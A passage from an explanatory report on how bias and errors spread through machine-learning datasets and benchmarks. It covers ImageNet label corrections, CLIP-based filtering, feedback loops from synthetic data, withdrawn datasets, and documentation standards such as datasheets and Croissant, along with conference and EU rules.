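Correcting ImageNet's test labels hardly changed the ranking of 34 models on the full test, but it changed the ranking greatly on the pictures whose labels were corrected. On those pictures, the large NASNet ranked first by the original labels and 29th by the corrected ones, while the small ResNet-18 went from last to first. The larger models had apparently learned to repeat the annotators' systematic mistakes. If mislabeled pictures made up 9% of the test instead of 2.9%, ResNet-18 would beat the larger ResNet-50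 by the corrected labels.

The reversal is probably exaggerated. Pictures suspected of being mislabelled were identified using ResNet-50's predictions, and a correction counted only if most workers preferred the label this method suggested. That favours models whose predictions resemble ResNet-50's, as ResNet-18's probably do.

*Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) collected new labels for ImageNet and compared models' scores on the old and new labels. The two scores were closely correlated among the weaker half of the models, but less so among the stronger ones. Several models agreed with the new labels more often than ImageNet's own labels did. Once models are this accurate, some further gains on the original test may come from matching mistakes in its labels.

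Wrong test labels can also disadvantage particular groups. If a test uses the biased tweet labels described earlier, a program that repeats the annotators' mistakes about African American English will score higher than one that labels the tweets correctly.

### What does a "general" benchmark measure?

In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) object to treating any dataset as a measure of general ability. The title comes from a children's book in which Grover, a Muppet, visits a museum that supposedly contains everything in the world. The museum has rooms for carrots and for things that can tickle you, and a door marked "Everything Else" that leads outside.

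Their main concern is construct validity, which is how well a test represents the ability it is supposed to measure. ImageNet's creators described it as an attempt to map the entire world of objects. Another benchmark, GLUE, is presented as a test of general language understanding. Its makers asked colleagues for ideas, received about 30, and chose among them partly on practical grounds such as licences and file formats. The resulting nine or so tasks are all in English and leave out much of what people do with language, so a model can do well on all of them without being able to do the rest.

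Companies can make even larger claims when they advertise. In January 2021, Microsoft described beating the human score on SuperGLUE, GLUE's successor, as "an important milestone toward general AI". Raji and colleagues warn that a high average score could also help justify releasing a product that fails a minority, as the low overall error rates in "Gender Shades" might have done.

Averages across several tests can mislead too. Raji and colleagues quote the machine-learning researcher Kiri Wagstaff, who pointed out in 2012 that 80% accuracy might be enough for classifying irises but not for deciding which mushrooms to eat.

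This argument is about what scores mean, so it doesn't show how often they have led people to choose the wrong model. It is strongest against sweeping claims. Raji and colleagues accept that benchmarks are useful, and want them to test specific, clearly described tasks.

### The case for shared tests

Without a shared test, it is hard to tell which methods work. According to a US government report that Raji and colleagues cite, few face-recognition developers had tested their programs on a common set of pictures before the government built one in the 1990s, so nobody could make informed comparisons. Once everyone uses the same pictures, developers can't make a weak method look good by choosing easy pictures.

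After years of use, researchers may have merely adapted their models to one set of test pictures. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* by making new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10. They followed the original procedures as closely as they could, including the instructions for the people who checked the labels.

Every model did worse on the new pictures, by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. But the order of the models barely changed. For ImageNet, the relationship was roughly

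new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2.

A model that scores 80% on the old test would score 68.6% on the new one, and a model that scores 70% would score 57.5%. The better model's lead grows slightly, from 10 points to 11.1. If later models had succeeded by adapting to the old pictures, their lead should have shrunk. Recht and colleagues think the new pictures were a little harder, because choosing only the easiest ones brought the accuracies back to almost exactly their old level.

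*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) reports that six well-known methods that had improved results on ImageNet brought similar gains when researchers trained them on ImageNot, a dataset built as an alternative to ImageNet.

This is good evidence that the progress was real, but it doesn't settle the worry about subgroups. Recht and colleagues took their new ImageNet pictures from Flickr, and from about the same years as the originals. They were testing whether the results would repeat on the same kind of picture, so they had good reason to preserve any geographic skew. Similarly, Model 1 would win again, by about 92.5 to 91.3, on a fresh test that also had 10% minority examples.

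Richards and colleagues' results partly support the defenders of shared tests. In a linear fit, ImageNet accuracy explained 93% of the variation in Dollar Street accuracy, so a model that was much better on one was usually better on the other. Someone choosing between a very weak model and a very strong one can probably rely on ImageNet, even for photographs of African homes.

But researchers mostly use benchmarks to choose between models with similar scores, and the ranking of such models can reverse from one benchmark to another. The English-only models beat the others by about 2 points on ImageNet but lost by about 1.5 points on Dollar Street. Accuracy is even harder to predict when the data contain a spurious correlation. *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) found that accuracies on two subpopulations then follow a moon-shaped curve instead of a straight line, so a one-point gain for the majority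 doesn't correspond to a fixed change for the minority.

Reporting each group's score separately would avoid much of this. Readers would see 95 and 70 next to 92 and 85, and could choose for themselves. But this works only if the test contains enough examples from the minority group. With 20 examples, chance alone could hide most of a 15-point difference.

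## How do biases pass into derived, filtered and synthetic datasets?

People also use old datasets to make new ones. They may copy examples from an old dataset, use a model trained on it to select examples, or have such a model write them. The new dataset gets its own name, and its users may not know what went into it.

### The ancestry of tuning datasets

A dataset's lineage is the chain of earlier datasets it was built from. Some of the longest chains belong to the question-and-answer datasets that developers use to tune language models after pretraining. In *Tracing the Roots*, Li, Shang and colleagues (2026) traced 83 popular tuning datasets back to their sources, which produced a graph of 430 datasets and 971 links.

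Information about datasets' sources is scattered across papers, blogs and web pages, so the researchers used language models to read them. For each dataset, one program read its description on Hugging Face and looked for references to other documents. Further programs read those documents and listed the datasets that had supplied material, leaving out any used only as tests or comparisons. They recorded the evidence for each link and a confidence level. Another program merged different names for the same dataset and deleted impossible links, such as a source newer than the dataset made from it. People checked the doubtful cases. The programs then repeated the process for each source they had found, stopping at datasets that had no known source or were released before 2020.

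The most reused dataset was hendrycks_math, a collection of competition problems, which contributed directly to 19 others. The longest chain had nine steps.

The total of 971 links is harder to interpret. FineWeb's sources account for 111 of them, probably because each web crawl counts as a separate source. The links also don't show how many examples each source supplied.

A dataset that combines other datasets can include the same material twice. For example, open-instruct-v1 includes both self_instruct and Alpaca, which itself draws on self_instruct. Researchers counted 46.48% of open-instruct-v1 as redundant. Duplication can strengthen a bias. If a team combines 10,000 biographies, 80% of them about men, with 10,000 that are evenly split between men and women, 65% of the combined set is about men. If the first set is included twice, the share rises to 70%.

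The researchers also looked for test questions that had leaked into training data. Omni-MATH is a benchmark of olympiad-level mathematics problems. It isn't listed as a source of Caco-1.3M, a tuning dataset, but Caco-1.3M draws on two collections that contain many Omni-MATH problems. As a result, Caco-1.3M contains 1,672 of the 4,406 Omni-MATH problems in the comparison (37.95%). A model tuned on Caco-1.3M could therefore do well on Omni-MATH partly because its training data included many of the problems. The true overlap may be larger, because the check found only exact copies.

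The study measured duplication and leaked test items, not social bias, but it shows that unwanted material can pass through two generations of datasets, apparently without the makers of the last one noticing. An offensive label could spread the same way if people copied the examples unchanged. But the makers of tuning datasets often rewrite the questions or have a stronger model answer them again, which could remove a bias or add a new one. The graph can't show which of these happened, and it omits any source that a dataset's makers didn't mention.

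### How CLIP selects pictures for new datasets

The web supplies far more pictures with captions than anyone can check, and many of the captions are useless. The makers of LAION-400M and its larger successor, LAION-5B, therefore used OpenAI's CLIP to decide which pairs to keep. If *p* and *t* are CLIP's lists of numbers for a picture and its caption, the score for the pair is their cosine similarity,

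(*p* · *t*) ÷ (|*p*| |*t*|),

where *p* · *t* is what one gets by multiplying the matching numbers and adding up the results, and |*p*| and |*t*| are the lengths of the two lists as arrows in space. The score is 1 if the arrows point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.

LAION-400M's makers discarded image-text pairs with a CLIP score below 0.3. DataComp, a later project for comparing data-filtering methods, kept the top 30% of pairs, which meant a threshold of 0.243 with the version of CLIP it used.

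A CLIP filter is meant to give a low score to a caption such as the file name "IMG_2041". But it may also give a low score to a good caption in Thai, because OpenAI trained CLIP on English text. Gaps in CLIP's training data can therefore affect a new dataset that contains none of that data. OpenAI never released the training data, so outsiders can't check what the gaps are.

In *Who's in and who's out?* (2024), Hong, Kohno and colleagues applied DataComp's filter to 12.8 million pairs from the project's raw collection and compared the 3.84 million it kept with the original set. In a sample of 100,000 captions, 35.5% were in English. The filter kept 48% of the English captions, which implies that it kept about 20% of the rest. The English share of captions would therefore have risen from about a third to more than half.

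Pairs from websites outside the West were also less likely to pass the filter. The gap was smaller among pairs with English captions, so language probably accounts for much of it.

One analysis of gender used about 11,000 pictures in which face-analysis software had found exactly one face. The software labelled 42.1% more of these faces male than female before filtering, and 63.9% more afterwards, so the share labelled female fell from about 41% to 38%. But among the youngest people, girls were more common than boys in the raw data, and the filter kept more of their pictures.

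Captions that mentioned gay, lesbian, bisexual or transgender people were less likely to pass the CLIP filter than captions that mentioned other groups. C4's blocklist of offensive words had a similar effect on text, although CLIP was not built to detect such words.

Hong and colleagues call the general pattern "exclusion amplification", because groups that are already rare in the raw data often lose a larger share of their pictures. Race was an exception, according to a rough classification based on CLIP's own representation of faces. About two thirds of the people in the raw pictures were White, but the filter kept a larger share of the pictures of Black and Latino people than of White people. It kept the smallest share of the pictures of Asian people.

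This doesn't show that CLIP rejected pictures because of who was in them. Pictures from stock-photo websites were by far the most likely to pass, presumably because these sites describe their pictures carefully to sell them. If some groups appear more often on sites with careless captions, even a fair filter would remove more of their pictures. Whether or not the filter is fair, anyone who trains a model on the filtered data will have fewer of those pictures.

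DataComp used CLIP because the best filtering method in its experiments included CLIP scores. It evaluated the methods by how well the resulting models performed on tests that included ImageNet, so a skewed benchmark can shape the next dataset as well as the choice of models.

### When models supply the labels

Suppose a photo website offers to tag its users' pictures automatically. Some people accept the tags and others write their own. A developer later trains the next version of the tagging program on all the tagged pictures, so the new version learns partly from the old one's wrong tags.

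In *Data Feedback Loops*, Taori and Hashimoto (2022) worked out how far a bias can grow in this situation. In each round, people label *m* new pictures and the current model labels *k*. δ is the amount by which a model exaggerates the bias in its training data. For example, if women are 70% of the cooks in the data and the model labels 72% of cooks as women, δ is 2 percentage points.

A simplified version of the argument shows where the limit comes from. Let *b* be the extra bias in the training data compared with the original human labels. New human labels have no extra bias, and the model's labels have *b* + δ. The training data stop changing when the new mixture has the same extra bias as the old data:

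*b* = *k*(*b* + δ) ÷ (*m* + *k*).

Solving this gives *b* = *k*δ ÷ *m*. The model's own extra bias is *b* + δ, which comes to

δ(*m* + *k*) ÷ *m*.

The extra bias can reach at most twice δ if people label half the new pictures, and at most five times δ if they label a fifth. Without any new human labels, there is no limit. Taori and Hashimoto proved that this bound holds as long as a model's exaggeration doesn't get worse with more data.

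The bound is useful only if δ is small. One experiment used pictures of activities in which about 70% of the people were women. The first model predicted "woman" 90% of the time. After 16 rounds of feedback, the figure was 95% when the model supplied half the new labels and 97% when it supplied 80%. Most of the exaggeration was therefore present before the feedback began. With a δ of 20 points, the formula would set no real limit in the 80% case, because it would allow the bias to grow by 100 points.

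The results were much better for simple pictures of animals and vehicles, half of which showed dogs. Even when the model supplied 80% of the new labels, the share of pictures it labelled "dog" rose by only 0.8 percentage points during the experiment. Its accuracy also improved, because it had more pictures to learn from.

The difference depends largely on how a model handles uncertain cases. A model that always guesses the majority will exaggerate it, as in the earlier example of the cooks. If two thirds of the cooks are women, the model could instead guess "woman" for a random two thirds of the unclear pictures and "man" for the rest. This would preserve the proportions, but the model would be right only about 56% of the time (2/3 × 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/3) instead of 67%. Taori and Hashimoto found that feedback amplified bias less when a model's answers resembled random samples from its training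 data. Some image classifiers behave this way without being designed to.

They found a similar pattern with GPT-2, a small language model. When it completed sentences by random sampling, 14.5% of completions were toxic both at the start and after 13 rounds. When it searched for the most probable completion, the toxic share fell to 11.5%, so feedback can also make an unwanted trait rarer. But the second method also raised the number of quotation marks per completion from 2.5 to 5.7.

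These experiments had a steady supply of new human examples in the original proportions. In the image experiments, the model produced only the labels, and the kind of pictures didn't change. Bias may grow faster if models produce the pictures too.

### When models make the pictures

Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot's *Fairness Feedback Loops* (2024) used chains of image generators to test how biases pass into synthetic datasets. They trained the first generator on real pictures and each later one on pictures from the generator before it. They also trained classifiers on the generated pictures, each with labels from the previous classifier.

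With the celebrity faces in CelebA, the generated pictures became useless for training a classifier within five generations, and the gender group that the study treated as the minority eventually disappeared from them. With FairFace, another collection of faces, the pictures also deteriorated, but the balance between groups survived. The researchers conclude that it is hard to predict which features of the original data will be lost.

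The models deteriorated much more slowly when real pictures made up half of the training data than when all the data were synthetic.

Wyllie and colleagues also chose training examples in each round so that every combination of group and label was about equally common. This usually made the results fairer, but it didn't help the chain of FairFace classifiers, because the first generator had produced too few adequate pictures of people who weren't white.

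### When models write the text

Developers more commonly add some model-written text to human text than train a model entirely on its predecessor's output. They do this because human examples are scarce or too expensive. *Understanding and Mitigating Bias Inheritance in LLM-based Data Augmentation on Downstream Tasks* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested how this affects bias.

In one experiment, researchers had Llama 3.1 write biographies of people in six professions, mostly using prompts designed to introduce a gender bias. They then fine-tuned Llama on a mixture of these and human-written biographies, with the model's text making up between 5% and 50% of the total. The tuned model became better at recognising men's professions and worse at recognising women's. It also recommended higher salaries for both men and women than before fine-tuning, but the increase was usually larger for men.

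Accuracy for women also fell when the prompts were neutral, even though Llama had written more biographies of women than of men for most professions with those prompts. A shortage of women therefore can't explain the result. The way the biographies described women may have mattered more. When the researchers repeated the process with neutral prompts and half the data synthetic, the gap in recommended salaries widened from round to round. Eventually the model also became worse at recognising men's professions.

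The opposite happened in a larger experiment with OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. After training on a mixture that was half synthetic, the model recommended higher salaries for women and lower ones for men, and it chose more women for jobs. The researchers suggest that OpenAI had already trained it to treat women more favourably and that the synthetic text strengthened this tendency. If so, the direction of the bias depends on which model writes the text.

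Small amounts of culturally biased text (10% or 20%) generally improved performance on tasks only indirectly related to the bias, such as detecting hate speech, but made the model worse at tasks such as detecting misogyny. The team tried three remedies, including a warning attached to the synthetic text, but none worked in every case.

In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, for five rounds on biographies it had written itself. The model either continued the opening words of human-written biographies or wrote new ones after seeing three human-written examples. The table shows the gap between how well it recognised men's and women's professions (higher is less fair) and its score on the multiple-choice test MMLU (guessing gives about 25%).

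| Round | Gap, continuing openings | MMLU | Gap, writing from examples | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human text only | 13.2 | 42.1% | 13.2 | 42.1% |
| 1 | 15.8 | 42.0% | 16.4 | 40.6% |
| 2 | 15.4 | 39.5% | 18.8 | 38.8% |
| 3 | 15.9 | 35.5% | 15.6 | 29.2% |
| 4 | 20.4 | 33.8% | 13.9 | 26.9% |
| 5 | 19.4 | 32.1% | 13.5 | 24.6% |

The researchers conclude that fairness gets worse before general ability does. The first round supports this, since the gap grew in both versions while MMLU scores hardly moved. They also note that perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts a text, kept improving. This is weaker evidence because they measured perplexity on each round's training text, and a model should be good at predicting text like its own.

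In the second version, the gap returned almost to its original size, but by then the model did no better than guessing on MMLU and had become worse at recognising professions.

The bias grew less steadily when the researchers started every round from the original model and changed only the synthetic text. This suggests that some of the growth came from training one model repeatedly.

All these experiments used small models or fairly small datasets, so they can't show how quickly bias would grow in a leading commercial model. But they give reasons to keep human data in the mixture and check results for each group after every round.

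### Datasets that outlive their withdrawal

Withdrawing a dataset does not remove the datasets and models that others have built from it. The creators of 80 Million Tiny Images withdrew it in 2020 after researchers found slurs among its labels, but CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 tiny images taken from it, is still one of the most common benchmarks in machine learning. CIFAR-5m, which Taori and Hashimoto used for the experiment with dogs, also derives indirectly from the withdrawn dataset, because its 5 million images came from a generator trained on CIFAR-10.

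CIFAR-10 did not necessarily inherit the slurs. Its makers chose ten categories, six of animals and four of vehicles, and had people check the pictures. CIFAR-100, which comes from the same source, is more likely to have inherited bias in how people appear because it includes categories such as "man", "woman" and "girl". Since datasets from the same source can differ in this way, each needs its own audit.

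Copies are a more direct problem because they can keep a withdrawn dataset in use. Peng, Mathur and Narayanan (2021), in *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship*, examined nearly 1,000 papers that cited three datasets of faces or people. Two of the datasets, Microsoft's MS-Celeb-1M (the celebrity photographs described earlier) and DukeMTMC (videos of people walking around Duke University's campus), had been withdrawn in 2019. Researchers continued to use both afterwards, through copies on other websites and through derived datasets. DukeMTMC-ReID, for example, contains pictures of the same pedestrians, prepared for programs that recognise a person across different cameras.

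Someone who downloads a derived dataset may never learn that the original is no longer available, or why. The problem may also extend to trained models. Hong and colleagues recount that LAION-5B went offline in December 2023 after an investigator identified thousands of images of child sexual abuse among the pictures it linked to. Taking the dataset down did not change the image generators that developers had already trained on it.

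In *A Framework for Deprecating Datasets*, Luccioni, Corry and colleagues (2022) proposed a standard procedure for deprecating a dataset, which means declaring that people should stop using it. Its makers would publish their reasons and a timetable, consider how the withdrawal would affect current users, and give people a way to appeal. They would also decide what happens to the remaining copies, since auditors may still need access to one. Journals and conferences would check whether new papers used deprecated datasets. A central repository would record withdrawals and changes, so that a notice would still be available if the dataset's website disappeared.

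Some of this has happened. NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, tells authors not to use datasets that their creators have taken down, except to audit or criticise them, and refers authors to a list of them. But a conference's rule doesn't bind companies or other publishers, and the central repository does not seem to be widely used. Even a complete list of withdrawn datasets would miss many derived datasets unless their makers recorded their sources.

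## What should a dataset's documentation say, and is it being written?

Most people who download a dataset have never met its makers, so they rely on its documentation to learn where the data came from, what the makers left out and which uses they intended. In 2018, three groups of researchers proposed standard ways to record this, and others have followed.

### From datasheets to Croissant

*Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) lists about 50 questions that a dataset's documentation should answer, in seven groups covering the dataset from conception to upkeep. The idea comes from electronics, where every component comes with a sheet of test results and recommended uses.

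| Group | What the makers explain |
|---|---|
| Motivation | Why they made the dataset, and who paid for it |
| Composition | What it contains, what larger set it is a sample of, how many examples come from each subgroup, and any known errors |
| Collection | How and when they got the data, who did the work and for what pay, and whether the people in it consented |
| Preprocessing, cleaning and labelling | What they changed or removed, and whether they kept the raw data |
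| Uses | What people have used it for, what might make later uses unfair, and which uses to avoid |
| Distribution | Who can get it, and under what licence |
| Maintenance | Who corrects errors, and what happens to old versions |

Dataset makers should read all the questions before they collect any data. A team that knows it will have to explain whether its sample is representative can still change where it collects data. For the same reason, Gebru and colleagues don't want software to fill in the answers. In a datasheet for TIMIT, the speech collection described earlier, the makers would have had to report under cleaning that they left out speakers with foreign accents.

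Emily Bender and Batya Friedman designed Data Statements to document language data. In *Datasheets Aren't Enough*, Winata, Anugraha and colleagues (2025) value them for including information about the people who label the data. If a Data Statement for a collection of tweets showed that none of the annotators spoke African American English, a user would have a reason to distrust the "offensive" labels on tweets in that variety.

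According to Ceccon and colleagues, most documentation formats describe data only in words, while the Dataset Nutrition Label, named after the panel on food packaging, emphasises correlations between columns. In a table of loan applicants, for example, a strong correlation between postcode and ethnic group would show users that a model could infer ethnicity even after they had deleted the ethnicity column. Ceccon and colleagues propose going further with a Data Bias Profile, which would report measurements of under-representation, label bias and indirect clues to attributes such as ethnicity.

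Google's Data Cards are a shorter format, which Gebru and colleagues call a lightweight version of the datasheet. Google released one with Open Images. Hugging Face has a similar template for the page that introduces each dataset on its site. One of the template's five sections, "Considerations for Using the Data", has space for social impact, biases and other limitations.

*Croissant Baker* (Al Attrach, Fani and colleagues, 2026) describes Croissant, a format for both people and software, as a structured file that lists a dataset's licence, its files, and the columns in each table with their data types. A program can then load the dataset without custom code, and a search engine can index it. A "responsible AI" extension adds fields such as collection, annotation, biases and limitations. Dataset makers fill in most of these fields with ordinary sentences, so a program can check that a field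 has been filled in but not that its contents are true.

### An entry for a fictional face dataset

Here is part of a datasheet for Staff Faces, an invented collection of photographs of 6,000 people.

| Question | The makers' answer | What a later user should notice |
|---|---|---|
| What is it for? | Testing whether a program can match two photographs of the same adult | Nobody has tested it for other tasks, such as guessing age |
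| Where are the photographs from? | Staff pages of universities and law firms in Ireland and Canada, 2016 to 2018 | These are posed, well-lit portraits, unlike pictures from a security camera |
| Who is in it? | 61% are men. 300 people have darker skin, of whom 120 are women. Nobody looks younger than 20 | There are few darker-skinned women and no children |
| Who labelled gender and skin type? | Three students in Dublin, from the photographs | The labels record how people looked to three strangers |
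| What did the makers remove? | About 900 photographs in which a program found no face | The program may have missed some groups' faces more often than others' |
| Does it reuse other data? | A quarter of the photographs come from a collection that its makers have since withdrawn | The reasons for the withdrawal may apply here too |
| Did the people consent? | Nobody asked them | Using the photographs may be unlawful or unfair to them |
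| Who maintains it? | Nobody since 2022 | Known errors will stay in the data |

Suppose a company tests a program that guesses gender on Staff Faces, and it gets 12 of the 120 darker-skinned women wrong. The measured error rate is 10%, but with so few people the true rate could easily be anywhere from 6% to 17%. The company can tell from the datasheet, before it runs the test, that the group is too small for a precise estimate, and look for a larger dataset.

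Readers can't tell which groups a dataset overrepresents if its documentation says only that the data might contain demographic bias. The instructions in NeurIPS's *Croissant RAI Metadata Editor*, an online form for researchers who submit datasets to the conference, advise against this phrase. They suggest describing the actual distribution, for instance that most annotators came from the United States, Britain and Canada and had higher education.

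The answer about removed photographs might be the most useful one in the table. A user can count the women in Staff Faces, but nothing in the finished dataset would show how many people's pictures the makers deleted.

### How much do makers write?

*Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI* (Yang, Liang and Zou, 2024) examined all 24,065 datasets on Hugging Face as of March 2023. Only 7,433 (30.9%) had a dataset card that wasn't empty.

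Popular datasets had fuller cards. Among the 100 most downloaded datasets with cards, 86% had some text in all five recommended sections, compared with 7.9% of those that nobody had downloaded. But the section on social impact, biases and limitations made up only 2.1% of the text in the top 100 cards. Makers who wrote this section wrote about 98 words on average, so the main problem was that most left it out.

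*Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories* (2025) checked 100 popular datasets from four repositories against a list based largely on the datasheet questions. Dataset makers were most thorough in explaining how to use their data, and gave very little information about how the data were produced or who would maintain them.

Research papers do better, at least at NeurIPS, which has had a separate track for papers about datasets since 2021. *On the Readiness of Scientific Data for a Fair and Transparent Use* (2024) looked at 232 dataset papers from the track's first three years. About 65% mentioned limits on how far the data could generalise, and 58% mentioned social concerns. In journals that publish descriptions of scientific data, the shares were 8% and 12%.

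The conference encouraged its authors to attach documentation, which probably explains some of the difference. They were also writing for readers who had been arguing about biased datasets for years, while many journal authors may not have expected anyone to train a model on their data.

*CroissantMiner* (Arda, Yavuz and colleagues, 2026), the newest large study, covers 602 papers about publicly available datasets. The researchers used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to fill in 30 Croissant fields from each paper. For 102 of the papers, at least three people then checked every field against the text. The table shows the share of papers that contained information for each field.

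| Field | 102 papers checked by people | 500 papers read only by the model |
|---|---|---|
| Intended uses | 100% | 100% |
| Limitations | 95% | 90% |
| Biases | 74% | 49% |
| Social impact | 66% | 42% |
| Who the annotators were | 43% | 30% |
| Personal or sensitive information | 30% | 26% |
| When the makers collected the data | 26% | 21% |

The two columns differ partly because the researchers picked the 102 papers by hand and the 500 by number of downloads. The model may also have missed statements that people would have caught. Even so, many papers about popular datasets don't mention bias, although nearly all of them state some limitation. The table also doesn't measure the statements' quality, since a single vague sentence counts.

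The low figures for annotators agree with older evidence. *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* cites a survey of more than 100 papers that introduced image datasets. Over a third did not describe the people who labelled the data, and only 7.8% reported their demographics. Paullada and colleagues cite a similar finding that the makers of face datasets often did not explain how they had assigned gender and race. Without that explanation, it is hard to judge a claim that a face dataset is balanced.

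### Drafts by language models

According to Arda and colleagues, people added more than 32,000 datasets a month to Hugging Face in 2025. Writing a Croissant file by hand takes 15 to 30 minutes, so writing one for every new dataset would take 8,000 to 16,000 hours a month. Several teams have therefore tried to automate the job.

The technical fields are easy to fill in. Al Attrach and colleagues built a tool that reads the files on a user's own computer and works out the columns and their types. On 25 datasets from NeurIPS, its types agreed with those in the submitted files for 97.9% of the columns they compared. But it fills in the responsible-AI fields only with what the user supplies, because it can't tell from a column of ages how someone chose the people in it.

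Arda and colleagues tested whether language models could find that information in papers, scoring their answers from 0 to 1 on 88 of the papers that people had checked. The best model in their ranking, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored 0.71 overall and 0.69 on the responsible-AI fields. Splitting the work between several model calls made the results worse. When a paper contained the information for a responsible-AI field, the single-call version left the field empty 2.4% of the time, compared with 11% to 15% for the systems that used several calls.

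The people who checked the original drafts found fault in 16.6% of their ratings. The answer was incomplete in 43% of these cases and belonged in a different field in about a fifth. Invented facts accounted for fewer than a tenth of the cases, or under 2% of all ratings.

These results are somewhat uncertain because another language model did much of the scoring and tended to be more lenient than people. Newer models may well do better.

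In *Less Is More*, Gan, Das and colleagues (2026) had four small open language models write descriptions of 252 datasets from London's public data site. The models received only the title, the title and column names, or both with some sample rows. Adding column names often made the descriptions worse. Sample rows tied the text more closely to the data but didn't improve its overall quality for human readers. Larger models might have made better use of the extra information.

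None of these inputs would contain information about how the data was collected. A model can still write a fluent description from a title alone, and a reader could easily mistake that description for the work of someone who knew the dataset.

Language models could make existing information much easier to find, such as a bias mentioned only on page 14 of a paper. They can't supply what the makers never recorded. If the makers of Staff Faces had not written down that they deleted 900 photographs, no model could recover this from the paper or the remaining photographs. Automating the documentation also removes the benefit that Gebru and colleagues cared about most, which was getting makers to think about a dataset while they could still change it.

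### Does documentation change what people do?

There is much more evidence about how often people write documentation than about whether it helps. Yang and colleagues found that the 30.9% of datasets with a card received 95% of the downloads. People may prefer documented datasets, but it is equally possible that makers write cards for datasets that are already popular, or that well-funded teams produce both better data and better cards. Gan and colleagues cite research that links clearer descriptions with more downloads, but the same doubts apply. More downloads would also not show that people chose datasets that suited their purpose.

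Some researchers have written datasheets for well-known datasets years after their release. *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* reports that these datasheets revealed signs of problems, and that the information could have led people to discover the problems earlier. It also cites research suggesting that documentation helps practitioners notice problems sooner. Whether documentation also leads them to choose another dataset seems to be largely untested.

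Two cases described earlier are discouraging. Researchers built prediction models from the Kaggle stroke table despite its uploader's warning, and they kept using German Credit after a corrected version came out. Errors in German Credit's documentation affected eight columns. For example, renters appeared as homeowners.

In both cases, anyone who looked could have found the information. Documentation is more likely to help someone who is still choosing between several datasets.

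### Objections

Documenting a dataset takes time, and the work is harder for some researchers than for others. *Reusable Templates and Guides For Documenting Datasets and Models* (2021) warns that strict standards could make it harder for inexperienced or poorly funded researchers to publish. In a survey after NeurIPS 2025, 16% of authors in the datasets track reported difficulties with their submission, mostly with hosting the data and producing the Croissant file.

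Gebru and colleagues accept that a datasheet always takes time, but think it saves makers some of the time they would otherwise spend answering users' questions. Half an hour is also very little compared with the work of building a dataset. Finding out the answers to the datasheet's questions takes the most work. A team that never recorded its annotators' backgrounds may have to contact hundreds of people, which is a good reason to read the questions before building the dataset.

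A second worry is that people will fill in the forms without thinking. Winata and colleagues argue that authors often give vague answers and that reviewers lack the time or guidance to challenge them. They add that people who use datasets seldom consult datasheets, largely because the answers are open-ended and hard to compare. They propose a scoring guide with ten headings, such as data sources and quality checks, which reviewers or language models could apply to every dataset paper. This would penalize vague answers, but the scores would still depend on what the dataset's makers chose to reveal.

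Dataset makers can also have reasons to be vague. When Gebru and colleagues tested their questions with product teams at two large American technology companies, the teams tended to avoid the section on legal and ethical matters. The researchers therefore removed that section and moved its questions into the others. After advice from lawyers, they also replaced questions about legal compliance with factual ones. They acknowledge that a datasheet can still expose a company to legal risk. If a company writes that nobody asked the people in its photographs for permission, for example, those people could use the statement in a lawsuit.

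Documentation can also go out of date, and a user who trusts an old description may be worse off than one who has none. The Iris dataset, a table of flower measurements used in many courses and papers, circulated for years in several versions with different values. Reported results for "Iris" are therefore not always comparable, and a version number would have prevented much of this problem.

The objection to documenting datasets that is hardest to answer is that nobody can read billions of web pages or ask the people in them about themselves. Even much smaller collections take a lot of effort to examine. Paullada and colleagues mention an artist, Pipkin, who spent hundreds of hours watching every clip in an MIT video dataset and suggested that its makers might know its contents less well than the workers they paid to label it.

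Makers can document a dataset usefully without describing every example. Dodge and colleagues, for example, learned a good deal about C4 from samples. The makers of a web collection also know exactly which filters they used, and can list them without inspecting the data. Counting people by demographic group remains difficult. Gebru and colleagues note that makers often have no demographic information, sometimes for privacy reasons. *AI Competitions and Benchmarks* (2024) adds that data-protection rules may forbid publishing attributes such as race or belief, which prevents outsiders from checking the balance themselves. Totals for a whole dataset are sometimes available even when individual records are not.

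### What conferences require

NeurIPS has the most detailed rules. It made Croissant files compulsory for dataset papers in 2025, and Al Attrach and colleagues could retrieve one for 426 of the 497 papers in that year's datasets track. On 4 May 2026, Vanschoren, Palla and colleagues announced in *Responsible AI metadata requirements for the Evaluations and Datasets Track NeurIPS 2026* that the file must now also include responsible-AI information.

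The requirement covers eight fields, while the full extension has about twenty. Under NeurIPS's guidelines, authors must describe any known or suspected biases, including selection bias, label bias and demographic skew. They must say which groups or situations may be over- or under-represented, and how this could affect a model. They must also list the datasets from which they derived their own, which would tell later users where the data came from, information that is often missing. Leaving out the required information may be grounds for rejection.

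This is a serious demand, but reviewers can mostly check only that an answer is there and sounds plausible. The first papers under the new rule are from this year, so it is too early to tell whether the answers are better than before.

Other conferences asked for less when Winata and colleagues reviewed their rules in mid-2025. ICML and ICLR, two large machine-learning conferences, did not require a datasheet or checklist for dataset papers. As far as the researchers knew, neither did the main computer-vision conferences, whose field produced ImageNet and most of the face datasets. The main language-processing conferences encouraged datasheets but did not require them. Interspeech, a speech conference, introduced a checklist in 2024 that included the languages in a dataset and the hours of audio, but neither item would show that a dataset with many hours of English has hardly any foreign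 accents.

### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act sets out its strongest requirements on bias in Article 10, which covers high-risk systems such as those that screen job applicants. Companies that provide these systems must examine their data for biases likely to endanger health or safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, and take appropriate measures against them. The data must also suit the place and setting where people will use the system. For example, a company could not simply assume that CVs from Germany are suitable data for a system it sells in Portugal.

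These companies must also keep technical documentation for regulators, and the Act mentions datasheets as a way to describe the training data. But Ceccon and colleagues point out that the rules don't define how to look for bias or how much effort is enough. Article 10 was due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying it by more than a year.

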